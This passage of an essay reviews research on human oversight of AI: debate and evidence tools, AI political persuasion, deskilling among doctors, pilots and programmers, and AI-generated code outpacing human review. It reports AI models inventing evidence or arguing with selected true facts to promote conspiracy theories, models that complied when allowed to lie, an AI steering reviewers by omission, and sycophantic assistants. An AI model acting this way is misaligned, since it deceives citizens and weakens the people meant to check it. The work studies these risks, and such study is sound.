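### Evidence without a verdict

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, objects to starting with a recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he observes that when a tool simply gives its answer, experts tend to fall back on their own expertise and novices rely on the tool too much. He proposes that the reviewer name the possible answers and the tool show the evidence for and against each, without choosing one. A screener at Solve might ask for evidence that a venture has a working prototype and evidence that it doesn't, and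 get passages from the application for each.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le et al., 2024) compared an evidence tool of this kind with one that gave a recommendation and one that gave only an explanation. People using the evidence tool decided more accurately and relied on the AI less, but they were slightly more likely to miss good advice than people who received a recommendation.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), an older study, separates evidence from argument more sharply. Participants answered questions about long texts they hadn't read in full. Some saw arguments for a right answer and a wrong one, written by people who knew the text. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but short extracts from the text, also chosen by people, did.

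Whoever chooses the extracts still has a lot of influence. If an AI selects them, it can steer the reviewer by what it leaves out, and she may not notice because she never sees a conclusion to disagree with. A reviewer could test for this by reading the whole file in a sample of cases. Reviewing extracts also takes more time than accepting a verdict, and a manager with a backlog may not allow it.

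### Two AIs on opposite sides

A second AI can also bring out what the first one omits by arguing against it. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two language models a long story and a question with two possible answers. Each model argued for a different answer. Human judges who couldn't read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time after the debate, compared with 60% without any help. AI judges weaker than the debaters also improved, from 48% to 76%.

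The 60% baseline exaggerates the benefit of debate, because people who can neither read a story nor ask anyone about it are bound to do badly. A single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, is a fairer comparison. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested this with human debaters and found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) used AI debaters and claims about COVID-19. Judges were again more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, by about ten percentage points, though debate helped people who were sceptical of mainstream views less than it helped others.

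These results seem to conflict with Parrish's, in which opposing arguments didn't help, but the experiments differed in several ways. Khan's debaters were more capable and could respond to each other over several rounds. The software also marked each quotation that really appeared in the story, so a judge could tell at a glance whether a debater had invented one. The experiments don't show how much each difference contributed, but the marked quotations are the same kind of help that worked in the mazes, since they let a judge detect one kind of lie with almost no effort.

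Each question in the reading experiments had one right answer, and the text contained the evidence for it. A debate about whether a Solve venture has a prototype would be similar, because either side could quote the application. But in a debate about whether an idea deserves an outside reviewer's time, both sides could quote accurately and still leave the screener with little to verify. According to Okoone, the newest version of the Solve study nevertheless proposes testing reasons for and against each application. That might at least stop the AI from giving reasons only for rejection, but it would double the screener's reading. At 200 words a side, reading about one criterion would take 100 of the 150 seconds.

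## Citizens weighing arguments written by AI

A screener at Solve could check the AI's reasons against the application. Someone who discusses housing policy with a chatbot usually has no file to check its claims against, no training in the subject, and no manager who might notice a mistake. Citizens still have to judge such arguments, because they elect the people who set policy.

### Nine minutes on politics

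*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on how well AI can change political opinions. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one or more of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference, in points, between their average rating afterwards and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

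The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions by about 9 points in conversation and by 6 points when it wrote a 200-word message instead. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Opinions about well-known politicians may be harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports on another experiment, in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

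A person who learns something relevant about housing should adjust their view, so a change of opinion doesn't show that they judged badly. What persuaded them, and whether it was true, matters more.

### Why facts persuaded, and what happened to accuracy

The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions. The table gives the approximate effect of each change.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
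|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Using personal information to tailor messages made little difference, despite widespread fears about targeting. Telling the AI to appeal to the user's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Making many factual claims worked best. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between the experimental conditions.

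Hackenburg and colleagues then had an AI with web search check more than 466,000 claims. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but claims from the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. So the instruction to use facts raised the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about two to more than nine.

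The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

They also estimated what a campaign could achieve with an AI that combined the most persuasive features. It would move opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

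An AI that makes one claim every 24 seconds makes about 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation. If each claim takes two minutes to look up, checking them all would take about 45 minutes. A citizen who spent another nine minutes checking would cover a fifth of them, and the AI could produce 20 more in far less time. Citizens also have little incentive to check, since nobody pays them to do it and a single vote rarely decides an election.

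### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can withhold judgement on an argument they can't check, but in experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, wrong AI advice made participants much less likely to withhold judgement. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do above search results. Participants declined to answer 35% of the questions when they had no AI advice and 1% when they had it. Their share of correct answers fell from 27% to 7%, so the advice must have led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right.

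Other participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. With AI advice on screen, they declined to answer 7% of the questions and got 14% right. The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to withhold judgement, not their capacity to do so. The effect of the payments partly supports this, since people who do better when offered ten cents must have had some unused ability. But even paid participants were right only about half as often as people without AI, and nobody has tested whether larger rewards would close the gap.

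The participants also didn't know that the advice was almost always wrong. Under the payment rule, it makes sense to answer whenever you think you are more than 50% likely to be right. Someone whose chatbot usually gets such questions right could reasonably expect those odds. The experiments therefore show what happens when a usually helpful tool fails without warning. People may decline to answer more often when they know a tool is unreliable. People don't always rely on AI too much. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes experiments in which 89 people used artificial advisers less than they could have.

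### Accurate arguments can correct false beliefs

Some of the best evidence that citizens respond to good reasons comes from people who believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 Americans who each described a theory they believed and their evidence for it. The treatment group then spent about eight minutes discussing the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied to their specific points over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still that much lower two months later. Belief barely changed among people who chatted with the AI about something else.

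*Science* has since attached an expression of concern to this paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the public dataset contained errors and that the published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the paper described. The researchers say a corrected analysis gives much the same results, and the journal is evaluating it. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the findings in two independent experiments.

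The original team has also repeated the experiment with new participants. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one possible cause of the effect at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, but the drop was only 3.8 points when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments. The effect did not clearly weaken when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds or presented the conversation as a debate, though the experiment could have missed moderate differences. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, similar conversations made Republicans less confident in their claims of election fraud.

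Replies of half the usual length were at least as persuasive, although they contained about 18 claims instead of 26. At the 0.3 points per claim that Hackenburg found, persuasion should have dropped by roughly 2.5 points. The number of claims may therefore be a rough proxy for something else, such as how well the AI answers the points that matter to the listener. If so, an honest persuader doesn't need to give people a large number of facts.

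### The same method works for falsehoods

The AI's evidence in these successes was mostly true, so they do not show that people can tell true evidence from false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which nearly 4,000 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and an AI argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants rated the arguments for the theory higher than those against it. The researchers' explanation is that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation".

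In a later experiment in the same paper, researchers allowed Google's Gemini 3 Pro to invent evidence. Of the claims it made for conspiracy theories, 89% were false, yet it still raised belief in them by 16 points. So people respond to what looks like good evidence. They may well notice when a claim doesn't support a conclusion, but they can't tell from the conversation whether the claim is true.

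Readers can save time by checking a few random claims instead of all of them, and distrusting the source if any is false. The table uses figures from these experiments to show how well this would work if a reader checked three claims and judged each correctly.

| AI's instructions | Side it argued | Change in belief | Share of claims that were false | Chance that three checks find a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
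| No safeguards | For the theory | +13.6 | 26.5% | 60% |
| No safeguards | Against the theory | −12.1 | 11.8% | 31% |
| Use only accurate arguments | For the theory | +4.6 | 5.9% | 17% |
| Use only accurate arguments | Against the theory | −11.0 | 4.0% | 12% |

Spot checks would often expose an AI that lies freely. But they could hardly tell the true side from the false one when the AI was told to be accurate, because an AI can argue for a false theory with true facts and leave out other facts that explain them away.

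Instructing the AI to be accurate nevertheless cut its misleading effect by about two-thirds and barely reduced its correcting effect. One reason is that the AI sometimes ended up arguing against the theory when it had to use real facts. When a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. The share of participants who would post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. When the AI argued for it, the share rose by at most nine points across the four models tested, and the increase was not statistically significant. Participants only wrote mock posts, but the result fits the idea that people judge more carefully when they could lose something by being wrong.

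Warnings also make people more cautious. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that a chatbot may have instructions to persuade them and may select its facts. The warning roughly halved the chatbot's effect on their political views. But suspicion can also protect false beliefs from correction. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. A politician could spread the same message to undermine accurate corrections.

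### Who could check on a citizen's behalf

Citizens have never checked most of the facts they vote on. They rely on other people to check for them, and those people need to be able to find errors, have a motive to report them, and reach whoever heard the false claims. AI makes each of these requirements harder to meet for some of the people who usually do this checking.

Journalists can check a television advertisement once for everybody who saw it. A chatbot holds a separate conversation with each voter, and reporters see none of them. They would need access to the records or have to pose as voters to test the chatbot. AI could help check that many conversations, as it did in Hackenburg's experiments. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) reports that AI could help counter election falsehoods as fast as they spread. But the researchers who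 reversed false beliefs knew who had heard which claim and could correct it within minutes, while a newspaper usually doesn't know which claims its readers have heard.

Courts can force a company to reveal how it instructed its system, much as the lawsuit against Cigna produced millions of pages of documents. But somebody has to sue first. Few people challenge a denied insurance claim even though they know about it, and a voter misled by a chatbot may never find out. A case could also take years and end long after the election, and misleading people with true facts may not be illegal.

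Political parties, campaign groups and other advocates have a strong motive to find the other side's mistakes and omissions, which helps citizens if they hear both sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Accuracy rose from 41% to only 58% after people read a debate between two AIs, and did not improve after they heard a single AI argue one side. The two AIs in the debate were equally capable, but a tenants' group facing a well-funded property lobby may not be able to afford an AI as capable as the lobby's.

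A citizen's own AI assistant could look up 20 claims in the time a person takes to read one. It may also be the most accurate substitute on factual questions. On questions from the same set, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time before reading any debate, far more often than people were after reading a debate. Its accuracy rose to 90% when it judged debates, but some other models gained nothing or did worse, so an assistant might be a poor judge of arguments by a stronger AI.

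The assistant must also act in the user's interest. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues gave four models permission to lie and instructed them to promote conspiracy theories. Three mostly complied, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused. Users normally can't see the instructions a company has given their assistant. If the persuader and the assistant run on the same model, they may also make the same mistakes.

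Assistants may flatter their users by agreeing with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that flattery made AI advice less effective at bringing people's views closer together, but that the information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery. People also have to believe the assistant. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) found that when Americans used ChatGPT to check claims about climate change, those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible. Still, in the conspiracy experiments, even people with little trust in AI lowered their belief by about 11 points more than the control group.

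Even a perfect fact-checker would leave part of the decision to the citizen. It could establish whether denser building has lowered rents elsewhere, but not how much a voter should care about rents compared with the character of the neighbourhood. Someone who asks an AI assistant how to vote is asking it to judge both the facts and how much each concern matters.

Citizens could rely on an assistant for the factual part of an argument without checking its answers if someone independent had tested it, the way Hackenburg and colleagues tested their AI fact-checker against professionals. Such a test needs people who can still work out the right answer without the AI.

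## Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

People can test an AI independently only if they can find the right answer without it, and they might lose that ability if they always work with AI. Some of the most direct evidence comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel, then slowly pulls it out while checking the lining for small growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which are harmless at first but can turn into cancer over several years, so doctors remove them. Adenomas can be flat, tiny or hidden behind a fold, and every doctor misses some.

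The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. But the rate also depends on the patients, since older people and men have more adenomas, and it doesn't show how many adenomas the doctor missed.

Detection software draws a box around anything in the camera picture that looks like a polyp. A doctor can judge a box in a few seconds, but to find a polyp the software missed, she has to search the whole lining as if she had no software.

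### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI detection software on some days and not others, as part of a trial called ACCEPT. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had almost 28 years of experience on average, found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

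The before-and-after comparison is observational, though it is often mistakenly called a randomised test of deskilling. ACCEPT randomised whether a patient's colonoscopy took place on a day with AI or a day without it. It did not randomise which doctors got used to AI, since all 19 did so at about the same time. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore explain the fall.

The doctors' working conditions changed quite a lot during the study. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. The doctors' total workload may have grown less, since they had stopped screening, but their mix of patients had changed. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues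 adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust fully for the reason for each examination, which was missing for 37% of patients. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't tell whether the doctors were hurrying.

With AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. A change in the patients or the pace of work would lower detection both with and without AI, whereas a loss of skill would explain the lower rate with AI only if it outweighed the software's help. Earlier randomised trials found that AI raised detection by about eight points, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gain appeared only because doctors in those trials had become worse at the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison. The data fit both a loss of skill and a change in patients or pace of work.

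Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review the published objections. One is that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, though advanced adenomas may simply be easier to see. Another is the small number of doctors, which matters because, in the paper's own breakdown, about two-thirds of the shortfall came from the five women among the 19. The women's combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell by about three points, which could be chance.

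Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in those three months, and it would be surprising if a skill built over 28 years faded with that much use. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be complacency carried over into unaided work, which a warning might be enough to reverse, whereas a doctor who had lost the skill would need retraining.

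### No lasting change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, planned their comparison in advance. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory examination of the tissue.

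| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, but using it on other days | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Without it, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced group's apparent gain of four points almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the colonoscopies in each phase.

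This trial wasn't randomised either, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The inexperienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after joining, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough that the trial doesn't rule out a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

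Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that any loss may wear off after doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its software, but less so for a reviewer who uses AI every day and has to notice its mistakes.

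A third study resembles the Polish situation more closely, because AI remained in use. According to Pedersen and colleagues, this three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could make a small loss hard to see.

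A trial could settle the question by randomising doctors instead of days. One group would work with AI for several months while the other worked without it, and then both would work without it. Each group would need to do about 820 unaided colonoscopies to reliably detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and somewhat more because results from the same doctor tend to be similar.

### What automation leaves to people

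Bainbridge (1983) raised the general worry long before these studies. She wrote about industrial plants, where operators supervised automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. To take over, an operator needs the manual skill to steady the process and the diagnostic skill to work out what has failed. But designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes her conclusion that "taking away the easy parts of the task" can make the difficult parts harder.

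An official might decide 2,000 cases a year, 40 of them hard. If software takes over the 1,960 routine cases, she still decides the hard ones but loses 98% of her practice. The routine cases also taught her what a normal file looks like, which is how she recognised an odd one.

Colonoscopy fits this argument only partly, because the doctor still examines every patient from start to finish. Airline pilots fit it better. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and graded how well the pilots coped.

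The pilots' hand-flying skills had lasted well, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows a pilot which way to steer) off. When the pilots flew this way on the approach to the airport area, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and the average miss was 732 feet.

The pilots' thinking skills had suffered more than their hand-flying. In another test they had to navigate by radio beacons without the computer that normally tracks the route, something none of them practised. They missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. Misses that large probably come from losing track of the plan, not from clumsy steering. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and made instruments show false readings, to see whether pilots would notice by comparing them with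 other instruments. Problems were more frequent and more serious across these navigation and failure tests than in the hand-flying tests. Casner told Inside Science that it is "flat-out intellectual work" for pilots without the computer to build a picture of where they are and keep updating it.

Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that found the same pattern in pilots who had stopped flying altogether for four months. They could still handle the controls but had become much worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

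Casner's pilots were still flying and were supposed to supervise the automation closely. But with the autopilot on, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more often under automation also did worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they stay mentally involved. With only 16 pilots, this is tentative, and the cause could run the other way, since a pilot who can't follow what the computer is doing may find it harder to pay attention. The researchers also had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so they had to infer that the skills had declined.

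Reviewing AI decisions consists almost entirely of keeping track of a case and noticing when something is wrong, and those are the skills that seem to fade.

### Skills that people never gain

The Polish doctors and the 747 pilots all learned their work before they had much automation. Someone who starts today may use AI from the first week and never learn to do the work without it. A study that compares people before and after they get AI would miss this, so researchers have to compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it.

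*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, 52 mostly junior developers had to write two features using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Trio is for asynchronous programs, which do other work while they wait for something such as a reply from a server. The experiment randomly assigned developers to work with or without an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

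The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the unaided group 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided group's score, though reports often give it as "17% lower". The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Anthropic attributes this to the unaided group making more mistakes with Trio and having to fix them, which gave them practice at debugging.

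Scores seemed to depend on how participants used the AI. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as much as the unaided group. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and another four, who relied on it to find and fix their errors, averaged 24% and worked slowly. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so more capable or curious people may simply have asked better questions.

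The quiz followed within minutes, so it didn't measure what the developers would remember a month later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a similar result over a longer lesson, from a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on maths practice, but 17% worse than the control group in an exam without GPT-4.

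In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also measured whether people gave up. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which then disappeared without warning. Everyone did the last three problems unaided and could skip any of them.

| Task | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
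|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right, but those in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers, so more weak participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

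The AI group is unlikely to have forgotten fractions in 15 minutes, but they had missed some practice and had perhaps got used to quick answers. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants weren't paid more for correct answers, so a reviewer with something at stake might persist longer. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts even an hour or builds up with daily use.

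Earlier technologies give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. They hypothesise that generative AI might turn out differently because it takes over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of learners practise in a style consistent with using AI. This change didn't come from established users changing their habits, and the study couldn't show that AI was the cause.

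If newcomers do learn less, an organisation might not notice for years. In a hypothetical department of 30 reviewers, each catches 70% of the errors in the work they check. Every year one retires and is replaced by someone who trained with AI and catches 50%. The department's average detection rate falls by only two-thirds of a percentage point a year, to about 63% after ten years. The next reviewers to retire are then the ones who remember how to do the work unaided.

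### Does a checker need to be able to do the task?

Losing the skill to do a task matters less if people can still check the result, as they often can with a maze or a legal citation. A doctor who has become careless at searching for polyps can probably still tell whether the AI has drawn a box around one.

Omissions are harder to check, whether in a colonoscopy or a draft ruling, because the checker has to redo much of the original work. A loss of skill should therefore do the most harm where checking was already slowest.

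In an invented example, the software finds 90% of adenomas, a doctor working alone finds 70%, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 3%. If the doctor's own rate drops by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in Poland, they miss about 4.5%. If she stops searching outside the software's boxes, they miss 10%. When the software breaks down, the less skilled doctor misses about 45% of adenomas instead of 30%. So while the software works, whether the doctor keeps searching matters more than whether she keeps her full skill, which matters most when the software fails. In practice, the software and the doctor probably both miss the hardest adenomas, so the combined results would be worse than these.

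Direct evidence on checking is scarce. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors search without AI, but didn't test whether the doctors had become worse at rejecting the software's false alarms or finding what it had missed. Casner's failure tests and Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closer, since both asked people to find faults. But the pilots were checking instruments, and the developers were new to the library. None of these studies followed the same people over time and separately measured their skill at doing the task and their skill at checking.

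It is also unclear whether checking keeps a person in practice. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that people develop a skill by attempting something, failing and revising, and that looking at finished work is no substitute. They point out that nobody learns to prove theorems just by reading completed proofs. If they are right, a reviewer could read thousands of AI decisions a year and still grow less able to judge them. But their argument is theoretical and mostly about how people acquire a skill. An expert might need much less practice to maintain one.

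Researchers could use recorded colonoscopies to test whether searching and checking decline together, without putting patients at risk. Doctors who had used AI for different lengths of time would watch the same recordings, some with no boxes and others with false boxes and unmarked polyps, and the researchers would compare their scores.

### Keeping in practice

The trial at the Polish centres switched the software off for about half of the colonoscopies, and detection in those procedures still fell. If AI was responsible, scheduling regular work without it isn't enough to protect a skill, at least when nobody tells the doctors how they are doing. A centre could provide that feedback by publishing each doctor's unaided detection rate every few months, although a change of a few points would mean little until a doctor had done several hundred colonoscopies.

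Unaided days may also mean that doctors miss adenomas in some patients. A doctor who does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for a tenth of them would examine 100 people without it. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points, as in the pooled trials, about eight of those people would leave with no adenoma found, though the doctor would have found one with AI. With the three-point difference in the Polish data, the number would be about three.

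It isn't clear how much harm this would do. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancers. Pedersen and colleagues found no benefit for experienced doctors, and if that is right, these doctors' patients would lose nothing. But *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies, mostly of American veterans, in which AI increased detection at every skill level.

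Doctors could avoid the trade-off by inspecting the bowel unaided first and then again with the software on. The patient would benefit from both inspections, and the doctor would learn straight away what she had missed. The experienced Norwegian doctors typically took nine minutes over the inspection, so a second one might add almost nine more. A clinic could do this for one patient in ten without much disruption.

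Simulators suit failures that are too rare or too dangerous to practise on real cases. An instructor can stage ten instrument failures in an afternoon and knows the right response to each. Casner's results suggest spending that time on navigation and spotting faults, since pilots' hand-flying skills need less attention. But instructors can only stage failures they have thought of, and trainees who expect something to go wrong will be more alert than on an ordinary day.

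Aviation rules already treat thinking skills as quicker to fade. Casner and colleagues explain that pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in conditions where they navigate by sight. The limit for flying on instruments, which demands more thinking, is six months. The tests for human reviewers in Britain, California and Colorado cover competence, knowledge or expertise, but not when the reviewer last did the work without a machine. A similar limit would be easy to write, but its length would be a guess, because nobody has measured how quickly a benefits officer or a claims doctor gets out of practice.

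The remedy for people who are still learning is to let them struggle with a task before AI helps. Liu and colleagues report that in Bastani's trial, a version of the AI designed as a tutor did less harm than unrestricted access. They doubt that such features will be enough, because handing work to AI is so tempting. An employer can reduce that temptation, for example by giving juniors some tasks to do without AI or by testing orally whether they understand what they submit.

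Employers may not do so, however. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who left everything to the AI finished in under 20 minutes, compared with about 25 for those who worked by hand. A manager sees the time saved immediately, but the gap in understanding shows up later, when someone has to find a bug, and by then the developer may work for another company.

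## A software company where AI wrote faster than people could review

Software developers routinely check each other's code for bugs before it reaches users, a process called code review. A developer submits each change as a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed and describes what the change does and why. One or more colleagues read the request, comment on particular lines, and approve it or ask for revisions. Once the request is approved, the developer can merge the change into the company's shared code. AI tools can write the description as well as the code, so the reviewer may be checking an AI's reasons as well as its code.

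A software company has better conditions for human review than most offices, because reviewers are programmers who can see the whole change and run it to check whether it works. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied an unnamed mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

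### Three times as many requests

The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. People reviewed 68% of requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%.

The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 requests.

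| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The number of requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Requests also got longer, with the median rising from 35 changed lines to 61. So reviewers were probably doing about as much detailed checking as before, spread over far more code. The ten reviewers in the invented office were in the same position when their workload tripled.

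Reviewers who approve a request silently may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, and they approved half of all requests silently before AI wrote much of the code. The records don't show how long anyone spent reading. But reviewers probably gave each request less attention once the requests doubled in number and grew longer.

Detailed review didn't become faster either. Among merged requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before volume grew. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by bypassing human reviewers. The company's official target counted only merged requests, so a manager following it would have seen output rise but missed the change in who was checking the work.

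### Why steady quality measures are only partly reassuring

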